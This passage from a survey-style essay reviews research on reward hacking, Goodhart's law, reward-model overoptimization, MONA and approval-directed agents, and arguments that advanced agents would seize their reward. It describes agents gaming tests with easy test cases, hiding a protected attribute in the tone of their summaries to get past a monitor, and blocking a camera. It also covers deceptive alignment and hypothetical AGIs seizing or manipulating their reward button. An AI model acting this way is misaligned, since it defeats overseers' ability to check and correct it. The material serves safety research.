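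Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, for much the same reason that underrating did no harm above. A robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change by accident, so it hardly matters that its score gives no credit for doing so. They make an exception for simple behaviour with high worth and a low score. An agent may behave that way early in training, which leads its designers to trust the score, and then behave worse as its score rises.

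### Features that the score leaves out

Many scores are wrong because they omit something the designers care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world where a person values several attributes but a robot's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the robot must give up some of one attribute to get more of another.

They use the example of a system that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The score counts only the first two. To put numbers on this, suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

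| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

For the first half of the process, raising the score reliably improves the intended outcome. After that, each gain in revenue or engagement does more harm than good, and the system ends up worse than it began.

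The loss is modest here only because nothing can fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. Its key assumption is that, for any given level of worth, the possible states worth at least that much form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or bad. This typically holds because of diminishing returns. Under this assumption, fully optimizing any score that omits an attribute brings the true worth down to any level you name, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

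Suppose a diamond evaluator counts stones and ignores the town's water supply. A factory may be able to make a few more diamonds by draining the reservoir. The factory's score keeps rising while its real worth falls, so the overrating e is limited only by how much damage the factory can do.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave unchanged every attribute that the score omits. Any rise in a suitable score is then a real gain, but the robot has to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. The second is for the designer to keep revising the score so that it covers whatever matters most at the moment. They prove that this leads to improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to how often the designer revises the score.

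### Knowing when to stop

In the table above, the designer would have done best to stop the system midway. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure is no longer a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why a measure can work for a while and then fail, and when an optimizer should stop.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state. Total reward is a linear function of these frequencies, and the possible frequencies form a solid with flat sides. The score and the true reward each correspond to a direction in this space, and the angle θ between the two directions measures how much the score differs from the true reward.

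A walker wants to go north, but her compass points 60 degrees too far east. On open ground, every metre she walks by the compass takes her half a metre north. Then she meets a wall that runs 20 degrees south of east. If she follows it, each metre still counts as 0.64 metres of progress by the compass but takes her farther south. Training behaves roughly the same way when it reaches the edge of what is possible and continues along it.

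If designers know that the angle is at most θ, they can stop as soon as progress becomes too slow:

$$\frac{J_{\text{score}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{score}}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} \;<\; \sin\theta \cdot \lVert R_{\text{score}} \rVert$$

The left side is the gain in score per unit of change in the frequencies η, and the last term is the length of the score's direction within the space of possible frequencies. For the walker, the threshold is the sine of 60 degrees, about 0.87. Along the wall, her score rises by only 0.64 per unit of distance, so she stops there. The rule works because any step that raises the score faster than the threshold must also be a gain under every true reward within the angle θ.

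Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial worlds with randomly generated rewards. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. Real designers don't choose their scores at random, so this figure is weak evidence of how often real scores fail. Early stopping prevented all of these falls, but it lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the kind of world. It loses reward because it guards against a fall in any true reward that the angle allows, and most of those rewards would have kept rising. If designers underestimate the angle, early stopping no longer guarantees that the true reward won't fall.

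### Keeping close to familiar behaviour

Designers usually choose a score because it works for behaviour they have already seen. Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy accordingly, as a score that correlates with the true reward in the situations that some *base policy* visits. The proxy is hackable if the policy that scores highest on it gets less true reward than the base policy.

In a traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars shared the road with many human drivers. The designers wanted short commutes and scored the average speed, which is a sensible stand-in as long as people drive normally. Cars trained on speed alone blocked the highway's on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved faster while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

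*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition, which is more lenient than Skalse and colleagues' definition because it excludes reversals that leave the agent better than the base policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the true improvement ΔV over the base policy, given the improvement in score ΔG and the correlation r:

$$\frac{\Delta V}{\sigma_V} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta G}{\sigma_G} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

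The two σ's are standard deviations under the base policy. χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the agent has moved from that policy. It is the ratio of how often the agent visits a situation to how often the base policy does, averaged over the situations the agent visits, minus 1. The agent must never enter a situation that the base policy never enters.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the score improves by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward improves by at least half a standard deviation. If the agent moves further away for the same gain, so that χ² is 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25 standard deviations, and the formula no longer guarantees any improvement.

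This suggests subtracting a penalty for χ² from the score during training. The usual penalty compares the agent's choices with the base policy's in each situation. The penalty used by Laidlaw and colleagues also compares which situations the two policies get into. The table gives the true reward they measured in three of their five settings. Higher is better, and the traffic and blood glucose rewards are in thousands.

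| Training | Traffic | Blood glucose control | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Score alone | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Score with the usual penalty | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Score with the χ² penalty | −1.15 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | not tested |

The difference is largest for blood glucose, where the effect of slightly smaller insulin doses builds up over time and leaves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. The comparison somewhat favors both penalties, because the table shows results for the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which real designers could not observe.

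### Rare and enormous errors

The "usual penalty" comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a language model's answers, a second model called a *reward model* learns to predict their preferences, and further training adjusts the language model to earn high predicted scores. Training also penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model:

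$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of an answer x under the new and the original model.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether this penalty protects designers from errors in the reward model. They split the score into true worth and error, and find that the answer depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, and light-tailed otherwise. If the scores under the original model are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small divergence. If the heavy tail comes from the errors and true worth is light-tailed, such a policy can score this well without being any more useful than the original model. They call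 this "catastrophic Goodhart".

Suppose the evaluator's error exceeds x with probability 1/x² on the original model's answers. An error above a million then occurs once in a trillion answers. A new policy could give such an answer once in 10,000 times and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would rise by about 100, while its divergence from the original model would be only about 0.002. If it instead gave answers with errors of 100 million once in 100,000 times, the average score would rise by about 1,000 and the divergence would fall to about 0.0002. Users would notice almost nothing, and their answers would be no better than before. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 100 would require a divergence of at least 5,000.

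Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true worth, and true worth has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty enough makes the true worth of the best policy as large as you like. They concede that real reward models seem to violate the independence assumption.

A similar distinction applies to an agent that accepts any plan whose score exceeds a threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually brings the average worth of an accepted plan back to that of an ordinary plan, because almost all the plans that pass do so only because of errors in their scores. Average worth keeps rising with the threshold if the errors are independent and sufficiently light-tailed.

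Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to find out which case applies in practice, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with extreme scores. Using the best string they found 1 percent of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, and would have required a divergence of about 13 because the string was so improbable. Both reward models were small by current standards, and the search covered odd strings, not persuasive arguments or plans carried out in the world. Kwa and colleagues expect that future sources of reward could be heavy-tailed, since many quantities in the real world are.

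Even with heavy tails, training will not necessarily find the catastrophic policies, because other kinds of policies also score well. Designers can also rule out the catastrophic ones by capping the score, but the problem of ties discussed earlier remains.

### Choosing at random from the better plans

The KL penalty fails in this example because it allows the agent to make a few extremely rare answers a hundred million times more likely. In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, an agent that cannot do this. It starts from a base distribution of plans, such as those people would ordinarily consider, and ranks the plans by score. It then picks at random from the top fraction f, in proportion to each plan's original probability.

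No plan becomes more than 1/f times as likely as it was. For any harm that a plan might do, measured as a cost of at least 0, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[\text{cost}] \;\le\; \frac{1}{f}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[\text{cost}]$$

An agent that picks from the top 1 percent of plans is at most 100 times as dangerous as one that picks an ordinary plan at random. This limit holds even if the designers don't know which plans are harmful or how badly the evaluator overrates them.

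The earlier example of a flawed evaluator, in which one plan in 100,000 contains a trick that earns a score of 20, shows the loss this causes. The table gives the average worth of the chosen plan both when the trick plans are worthless and when they do serious damage.

| How the agent chooses | Chance of a trick plan | Average worth if tricks are worth 0 | Average worth if tricks are worth −1,000 |
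|---|---|---|---|
| Any plan at random | 0.001% | 0 | −0.01 |
| At random from the top 10% | 0.01% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| At random from the top 1% | 0.1% | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| At random from the top 0.1% | 1% | 2.4 | −7.6 |
| Highest score among a million | over 99.99% | about 0 | about −1,000 |

How selective the agent should be depends on how much damage a trick can do, which designers may not know. The risk also grows with repetition. An agent that picks from the top 1 percent a thousand times has about a 63 percent chance of carrying out at least one trick plan.

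Quantilizing can make good plans more likely by at most a factor of 1/f, the same limit that applies to bad plans. This strengthens Turner's objection that someone must first choose a suitable base distribution. Suppose only one in a million of the plans people would ordinarily consider solves a new problem. An agent that picks from the top 1 percent will solve it at most once in 10,000 attempts. To do better, the designers must either pick from a much smaller fraction, which weakens the protection against bad plans, or find a base distribution that already contains many solutions, which is a large part of the original problem. Quantilizing therefore seems best suited to tasks that people can already do fairly well and want done somewhat better.

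### Reward-model overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of how worth changes as an agent optimizes a flawed score, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judges are expensive, so they measured true worth with a "gold-standard" reward model instead. They trained other reward models on its preferences, optimized language models against those, and scored the results with the gold model. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off and fell. They call this *overoptimization*.

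"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning needed more divergence from the initial model both to improve the answers and to overoptimize them, but the relationship between the proxy and gold scores was similar for both methods. Larger language models reached their best gold score at about the same divergence as smaller ones, and the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about as large. This is mildly encouraging about more capable agents, but these models were not deliberately looking for flaws in an evaluator they understood.

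Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data too, but they did not find a clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted divergence and σ the standard deviation of true worth among possible answers, the average improvement Δ satisfies

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

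where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The data limit how much a policy can improve because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The data carry no information about any other answer, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. If the worth of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution, the best of n draws grows only with the square root of log n. Increasing the number of relevant answers from a thousand to a million would therefore raise the limit by only about 41 percent. Designers should let K grow in line with log(pM). A smaller K leaves possible improvement unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization with no prospect of further gain.

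In their experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply the preferences, and trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. Their formula accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results and fitted better than the alternatives they tried. It held for best-of-n sampling and for another way of shifting the policy towards high scores, with and without noise in the preferences.

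The formula gives an upper bound on how much designers can gain, but it doesn't limit how much they can lose. Aouad and colleagues mention a related 2026 model by Marklund and others, in which an agent that optimizes over a large space of outcomes does catastrophically badly with high probability.

All of these language-model experiments also judge one reward model by treating another as the truth. Laidlaw and colleagues considered training a language model directly on their larger, supposedly true reward model, and found that with enough optimization that reward model could be hacked too.

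## When an agent that wants good evaluations still does the intended work

An agent that wants only a high score may still make diamonds, because making them may be its best way to get that score. This is *instrumental alignment*, in which the agent pursues the intended outcome as the best means to something else it wants. Employers rely on it all the time. For example, restaurants get their dishes washed by paying people to do it, since it is hard to make anyone passionate about washing dishes.

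For such an agent, the evaluator's flaws matter only if exploiting them looks better than working. Suppose honest work earns a score of s. A trick earns M, which is more than s, if it succeeds, and L, which is less than s, if the designers catch it. If the agent thinks the trick will succeed with probability q, it prefers to work as long as

$$q < \frac{s-L}{M-L}$$

Suppose honest work scores 90 and a failed trick scores 0. If a successful trick scores 1,000, the agent will try it when it is more than 9 percent sure of success. If the designers cap scores at 100, it has to be more than 90 percent sure. If they also give a failed trick −100, it has to be more than 95 percent sure. Caps and penalties therefore help a lot against an agent that thinks it might fail, but they do nothing against one that is certain it will succeed.

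### Four conditions

Instrumental alignment first requires that good work earn a high score. If the evaluator underrates a better way of making diamonds, the agent has no reason to use it. Designers can notice this when they eventually learn the results and can compare them with the scores. It is much harder to notice with work they can't check, such as a long theoretical argument.

The agent must also believe that good work will earn the score. *Reward button alignment* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) quotes Nick Bostrom's list of reasons for an AI to doubt this. The operator might change his mind, demand more than he first asked for, fail to see that the AI has done its part, or become incapacitated. An agent that expects no reward for good work loses less by cheating. Designers may notice its distrust if it stops making an effort, and they can build a record of keeping their promises. A false belief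 can also help the designers. If the agent thinks they inspect every diamond when they inspect one in ten, it will behave well until it finds out.

The agent must also have no easier way to get a high score than doing the intended work. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares a reward-motivated AI to a hungry dog. Hunger makes the dog more willing to obey, but only while obeying seems the best way to get food. The dog is much less willing if the trainer can't see it or if there is spilled food nearby. For the diamond agent, the equivalent of spilled food could be a convincing fake or some influence over the evaluator. This failure is hard to notice because a successful trick produces the same high score as successful work. To detect it, designers need another measure of the outcome that the agent can't influence.

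Finally, all of this must remain true as the agent becomes more capable. In the example with capped scores, the agent works honestly whether it gives a trick a 5 percent or an 85 percent chance of success. The designers therefore see no gradual decline that might warn them before the estimate passes 90 percent, and they can infer little from years of good behaviour about what the agent will do afterwards.

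Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that this last condition tends to fail in complex environments. They grant that most known cases of reward hacking (getting a high reward in a way the designers would not want) are benign, and that designers can usually fix them by changing the objective. But they argue that once an agent is capable enough, pursuing any fixed objective about consequences tends to end in catastrophe, and they give formal conditions under which it provably does. If they are right, instrumental alignment under a fixed evaluator is at best temporary.

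### Judging single actions

One way to close off cheaper routes is to stop the agent from planning towards a future score. Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents* in 2014. At each moment, such an agent takes the action that its overseer would rate most highly on reflection:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \text{Approval}(a \mid s_t)$$

Here s is the current situation. The formula contains no later ratings, so the agent gains nothing by preparing to trick the overseer tomorrow. If the overseer would disapprove of moving a box in front of a security camera, the agent leaves the box alone, even if blocking the camera would let it act unseen later. The agent can still act sensibly over long periods, because the overseer approves of actions that will be useful later.

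The agent can still look for a single action that the overseer overrates. Counting the options supports Turner's view that this risk is tolerable only if the possible actions are few and simple. An agent that plans 20 steps ahead, with ten possible actions at each step, can search 10²⁰ plans for one that fools the evaluator. An approval-directed agent compares only ten actions at a time, and the designers can examine all ten. But if an action is a whole text, calling it a single action doesn't make it easier to judge. There are 10¹²⁰⁰ possible texts of 300 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, and one of them may well be an argument that misleads the overseer.

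### Myopic training with a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turn a similar idea into a training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). They distinguish *single-step* reward hacking, in which one undesired action earns a high reward, from *multi-step* reward hacking, which requires at least two actions together. MONA targets only the multi-step kind.

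Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an agent so that each action leads to the highest total of present and future reward:

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

The factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. If a trick pays off at step 20, training also strengthens the harmless-looking action at step 3 that made it possible. MONA replaces the sum over the future with the overseer's opinion:

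$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i) + r^{A}(s_i,a_i)$$

The agent takes an action and gets any immediate reward rᴵ. The overseer then judges how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task and gives an approval reward rᴬ, without observing what the action leads to. The learning algorithm credits the action with only these two rewards.

Farquhar and colleagues state a theorem about how MONA changes an agent's incentives, using the causal influence diagrams that Everitt and colleagues applied to reward tampering. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state and the two current rewards. The MONA agent still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer into approving its present action, but it has no incentive to prepare a later deception.

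Farquhar and colleagues' simplest test is a grid in which an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. If the intended route takes 10 steps, the agent earns 0.90. If it can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole in 25 steps, it earns 1.75. (The rewards per box and per step come from the experiment, but the step counts are only illustrative.) Agents that looked far enough ahead learned to block the camera. The MONA agent did not, because blocking it brought no immediate reward and the overseer saw no use in it. The MONA agent also performed the task more consistently when the overseer's foresight was better. Even when they made that foresight much noisier, Farquhar and colleagues could still find a planning horizon that was long enough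 for the intended task but too short for blocking the camera.

### Tests on language models

Two further tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model by current standards, and had two steps each. In both, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, so they differed only in whether the reward for the second step also affected the first step.

In a programming task, the model had to write ten test cases for a problem and then write code that passed them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code depended on how many of these tests it passed, and counted ten times as much as the reward for the tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, for example with the same right answer every time, and then code that passed them without solving the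 problem. This earned a high measured reward, but the code did badly on separate tests that the model had not written. MONA agents earned less measured reward and did better on the separate tests. Each method had ten training runs. The researchers had told the model that it was a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement, and they think this affected learning in subtle ways.

In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the rewritten text alone. In the data Farquhar and colleagues generated, the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched the right answer 70 percent of the time, and nationality matched it every time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Both methods kept the penalty below 0.002 out of a possible 1, so neither agent appeared to be cheating by that measure. But the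 agents trained the ordinary way made more accurate decisions than they could have made without nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, these agents performed much worse, while the MONA agents' performance hardly changed.

The ordinary agent had learned to hide the information in the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When she was Welsh, which in this data meant that the right decision was to accept her, the agent described her finances favourably. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the agent wrote that she had very little disposable income and that her employment history needed checking.

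This shows that the third condition can fail while the monitor reports nothing wrong. It is less clear that the monitor caused the agent to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the agent still used the hidden code. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality.

A fourth environment gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of colluding, including signals hidden in their opening bids, but under ordinary training they settled on the same competitive bidding as under MONA. The researchers suspect problems with the learning set-up. Still, an incentive to cheat does not guarantee that agents will learn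 to cheat.

### What the overseer may look at

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version in which a fixed copy of the model finished the loan task and actions were approved if they led to good results. The agent again learned the trick, writing summaries whose tone led the fixed copy to use nationality without any explicit mention of it.

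They rank several sources of approval by safety. The safest is an overseer who asks whether an action would help if they were doing the task themselves, but this limits the agent to plans they could carry out. They expect it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the action will be to the agent, again without seeing the result. A prediction market might forecast better, but its traders could notice the hidden nationality, expect a high reward, and bid the price up. The overseer would then reward the trick without understanding it. If the overseer bases approval on the real outcome, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again.

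The cost of the method is that agents won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It baffled top players, who at first took it for a blunder and understood only after the game how good it was, so a human overseer would probably not have approved of it. MONA agents can still surpass their overseers. If the approval for an action is the value that an expert could obtain by taking over afterwards, then an agent that maximizes the MONA reward does at least as well as the expert from every state:

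$$r^A(s_i,a_i)=\mathbb{E}\left[V_{\text{expert}}(s_{i+1})\right] \;\Rightarrow\; V_{\text{MONA}}(s)\ge V_{\text{expert}}(s)$$

The value V here is measured reward, so the result does not help if the measure itself is wrong.

MONA offers no protection when the agent can carry out the trick in a single action. In the programming task, the agent could write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that designers can usually detect single-action tricks more easily than those that take several, and advise designers to make each step small enough to evaluate. They present MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for those of early 2025.

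In terms of the four conditions, MONA removes a large class of easier routes to a good evaluation but relies more on the overseer's ability to recognize good work. It also changes only what training rewards, so an agent trained one step at a time may still care about more than the next step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model may pursue multi-step tricks that its training did not encourage, for instance because of a character its developers gave it.

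### Working for a button

Byrnes considers an agent that does care about later reward, and whose designers try to control the reward instead. His example is a "brain-like" artificial general intelligence (AGI), which learns a model of the world and uses it to plan. Its programmers connect the reward function to a physical button, so the AGI gets reward when someone presses the button. They then tell the AGI what it must do to get the button pressed. The AGI does the work only to get the reward, as someone climbs the stairs only to fetch a sweater.

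Byrnes calls this a terrible plan but thinks people will be tempted to try it. He expects it to work for a while because the target is so easy to learn. He says the AGI should first learn how the world works and then experience a few presses of the reward button, just as people become addicted to drugs by taking them, not by hearing about them. It should see the button being pressed on video so that it learns to associate the reward with the press. The designers should weaken or remove its other drives, such as curiosity, and should press the button whenever they have promised to. He thinks a few presses would be enough because a planner can work towards something it has experienced only once, as people do when they return to a restaurant after one good meal.

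In Byrnes's example, an owner gives an AGI $100,000 and promises to press the button one year after he can withdraw $1 billion from the account. During that year, accountants and lawyers look for anything illegal or underhand, and the police and the public have time to notice problems. The owner doesn't need to understand how the AGI made the money. This meets the conditions unusually well as long as the AGI can't get the button pressed in any other way. Byrnes admits that an AGI able to earn a billion dollars on its own could probably find another way, and suggests a smaller project, such as writing a successful app.

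A reader doubted that the AGI would keep wanting the button, since human addicts often wish they did not want the drug, or look for a better one. The reader suggested that a very intelligent addict might remove the craving or generalize it in some strange way. Byrnes replied that addicts want to quit because they have other desires, which the designers would have removed from the AGI. He agreed that the AGI might come to want something similar to the button press instead.

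He expects the plan to fail when the AGI becomes able to seize the button or manipulate the person who presses it. It might then force people to press the button, drug them until they want to, or build a robot to do it. It would probably want to get rid of most or all humans, because they could interfere. He can't say which of these it would do, since that depends on how its learned values carry over to new situations.

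Before this happens, designers might hope to ask the AGI for a better way to align AI, promising to press the button if they like the answer. Byrnes sees two ways for this to go wrong. The AGI could produce a plan that convinces them but doesn't work. Experts already disagree about what a good alignment plan would look like, so the designers could easily misjudge one. Or the AGI could find it easier to take the button than to solve the problem.

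The designers could set two copies of the AGI to debate the plan and reward whichever is more convincing. Byrnes finds this more interesting than he used to, but points out that both copies would gain by cooperating to take control of the buttons. He thinks solving alignment and explaining the solution to a human is harder than, say, persuading someone to let the AGI onto the internet. One commenter was more hopeful because he thought people could make much more of the valuable work verifiable. He would be far more optimistic about automating alignment research if a highly capable AGI did realistic work for a year without seizing the button. But as the calculation with capped scores showed, one would expect the same from an AGI that was waiting for better odds.

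### Whether an advanced agent would take control of its reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent will intervene in how its reward is provided, even if nobody tries to make it want a button press. In its setup, an agent has to learn its goal from what it observes. The designers send a large reward when something about the world pleases them, and the agent must work out what that something is.

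Suppose the diamond agent receives a number from a sensor that counts diamonds. Everything it has seen fits two explanations of its reward: that reward depends on how many diamonds there are (the *distal* explanation), or that it depends on the number the agent receives from the sensor (the *proximal* explanation). Ordinary work can't distinguish them because the number has always matched the diamond count. The agent can test them by holding a picture of diamonds in front of the sensor. If the sensor counts the pictured diamonds, the agent receives a high reward, as the proximal explanation predicted. No observation could refute the proximal explanation, because the agent can observe only the rewards it receives.

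Even an agent that finds the proximal explanation unlikely may want to run the test. Let p be its probability, r̄ the average reward per step from honest work, and T the number of steps the agent cares about. Suppose the test uses up one step, and that the agent can get a reward of 1 at every later step if the proximal explanation is true. The test is then worthwhile if

$$p\,(1-\bar r)(T-1) > \bar r$$

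Suppose honest work brings 0.8 per step. If p is only 1 percent, an agent will run the test if it plans over more than about 400 steps. An agent that plans over ten steps will run it only if p exceeds 44 percent.

The argument rests on six assumptions. Cohen himself has described designs and circumstances in which most of them could fail:

| Assumption | What could make it fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the origin of its reward, at least as well as people do | The agent isn't trying to get reward, so it has no need to investigate where reward comes from (the critics' view, which Cohen rejects) |
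| It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts on them rationally | It is a quantilizer, or is too pessimistic to try risky tests |
| It has no strong built-in bias against the proximal explanation | It has only ever encountered chess positions, so a world with hardware in it is a far more complicated hypothesis |
| Testing the two explanations is possible and cheap | It cares only about the near future, or it has stopped learning |
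| If no theoretical argument rules something out, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it | Designers seal the agent and its operator in a room until the task ends |
| A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one at any game it is possible to win | No AI ever becomes that capable |

Turner and Quintin Pope, another proponent of shard theory, deny that training with reward must produce an agent that pursues reward. One commenter defended their view with the example of a monk who understands that narcotics would feel better than any meditation, but avoids them because they would turn him away from what he cares about now. Similarly, an agent may have an accurate theory of where its reward comes from without wanting more reward. Even so, Pope suggested that the agent would probably want control of the reward button to prevent training from changing its values, whatever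 they were.

Cohen replied that some tasks can't be done well without deliberately seeking reward. If designers keep giving an agent unfamiliar video games and let it play each one 50 times, it has to use the rewards to work out what counts as success, then pursue that. The commenter objected that an agent might do this because it likes games or is competitive. Cohen answered that the agent's deeper reason doesn't matter, just as we can predict that Edward Snowden would be arrested if he tried to enter the White House, even if we don't know why he tried.

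That answer seems right only as long as the agent is trying to get reward. A competitive player may try hard to learn how a game awards points but have no interest in rewiring the scoreboard, because that wouldn't count as winning. The argument therefore applies most clearly to an agent that already wants reward for its own sake, such as Byrnes's AGI. For other agents, we would first have to show that training gives them this goal. The learning algorithm may also matter, since Turner's view mostly concerns algorithms that adjust behaviour directly, whereas Byrnes has in mind agents that plan with a model of the world.

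### When the score is a means as well

In *deceptive alignment*, the agent wants high scores only because they help it reach some further goal. Suppose an agent being trained to make diamonds wants to make glass, and understands that training will change this goal if its behavior reveals it. It makes diamonds to earn high scores so that training doesn't change its goal, and it plans to make glass later. Hubinger and colleagues argued that for this to happen, the agent must have a goal that extends beyond the current round of training, understand what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

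The evaluation-seeking agent and the deceptively aligned agent both make diamonds without caring about them, but different events would make them stop. If both come to believe that the designers will never score anything again, the evaluation-seeking agent loses its reason to work, whereas the deceptively aligned agent is free to make glass. They may also behave differently if designers leave an obvious way to cheat in a test. The evaluation-seeking agent wants a high score now, so it has a reason to cheat if it thinks no one will notice, and the designers can then catch it. The deceptively aligned agent may refuse, since being caught would ruin its chance to make glass later. Designers are therefore more likely to detect an evaluation-seeking agent than a deceptively aligned one.

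This advantage depends on the agent's time horizon. An agent that wants as many high scores as possible over the next thousand years has good reason to behave well today, refuse the bait, and wait until it can seize the evaluator permanently. In practice, it would be as hard to detect as the agent that wants glass. An agent that cares only about its score on the current task gains nothing by waiting.

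### Agents that want only the next reward

An agent that wants near-term reward may also be easy to satisfy. Bostrom described one way to arrange this in *Superintelligence* (2014), in the passage that Byrnes quotes. The AI values secret strings of numbers that its designers generated before building it, so it can't produce them by tampering with itself. The operators give it these tokens while it cooperates and destroy the rest if it tries to seize them. The first token gives the AI 99 percent of all the utility it could ever have, the second gives it 99 percent of what remains, and so on.

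Suppose cooperating carries a 1 percent risk of losing each token, and rebelling carries a 2 percent risk of losing the next one. Even if a single loss ends the supply, cooperation is worth about 0.990 of the maximum. Rebellion is worth at most

$$0.98 \times 0.99 + 0.01 \approx 0.980$$

even if it were certain to secure every token after the next. The AI therefore cooperates. If it instead valued 1,000 tokens equally, cooperating would bring it about 99 on average before the supply ended, whereas a rebellion with a 2 percent chance of losing everything would bring 980. The steep discount is what keeps the AI cooperative, because it leaves so little to gain from the distant future.

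Bostrom pointed out that the AI may trust its operators so little that rebelling looks safer, and that the scheme assumes people can tell whether the AI's work serves their interests. Byrnes adds that the passage is dated, since designers can't simply give a trained system a utility function of their choice. He thinks the tokens could still work with the kind of AGI he has in mind, but that they are only slightly better than a button on a wall.

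Redwood Research uses the dog comparison to argue for satisfying an AI's preferences when this is easy to do, instead of using them as incentives. If an AI wants reward to some extent, and developers need it to do a great deal of safety research that they can't follow closely, making reward scarce would not help much, because the AI could look for ways to get it without doing good research. An AI that already has the reward it wants can concentrate on the research. But this only helps if it has some other motive to do the research well, just as a well-fed dog has no reason to steal food but also no reason to fetch the newspaper unless it likes fetching.

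The case for accepting near-term reward seekers is therefore strongest for work that people can check soon after it is done. The agent's desire for reward then gives it a reason to do the work, and it has little to gain from a long-term plan against its designers. In research that people can't check, the agent has a reason to produce something that only looks good.

### Safety that depends on circumstances

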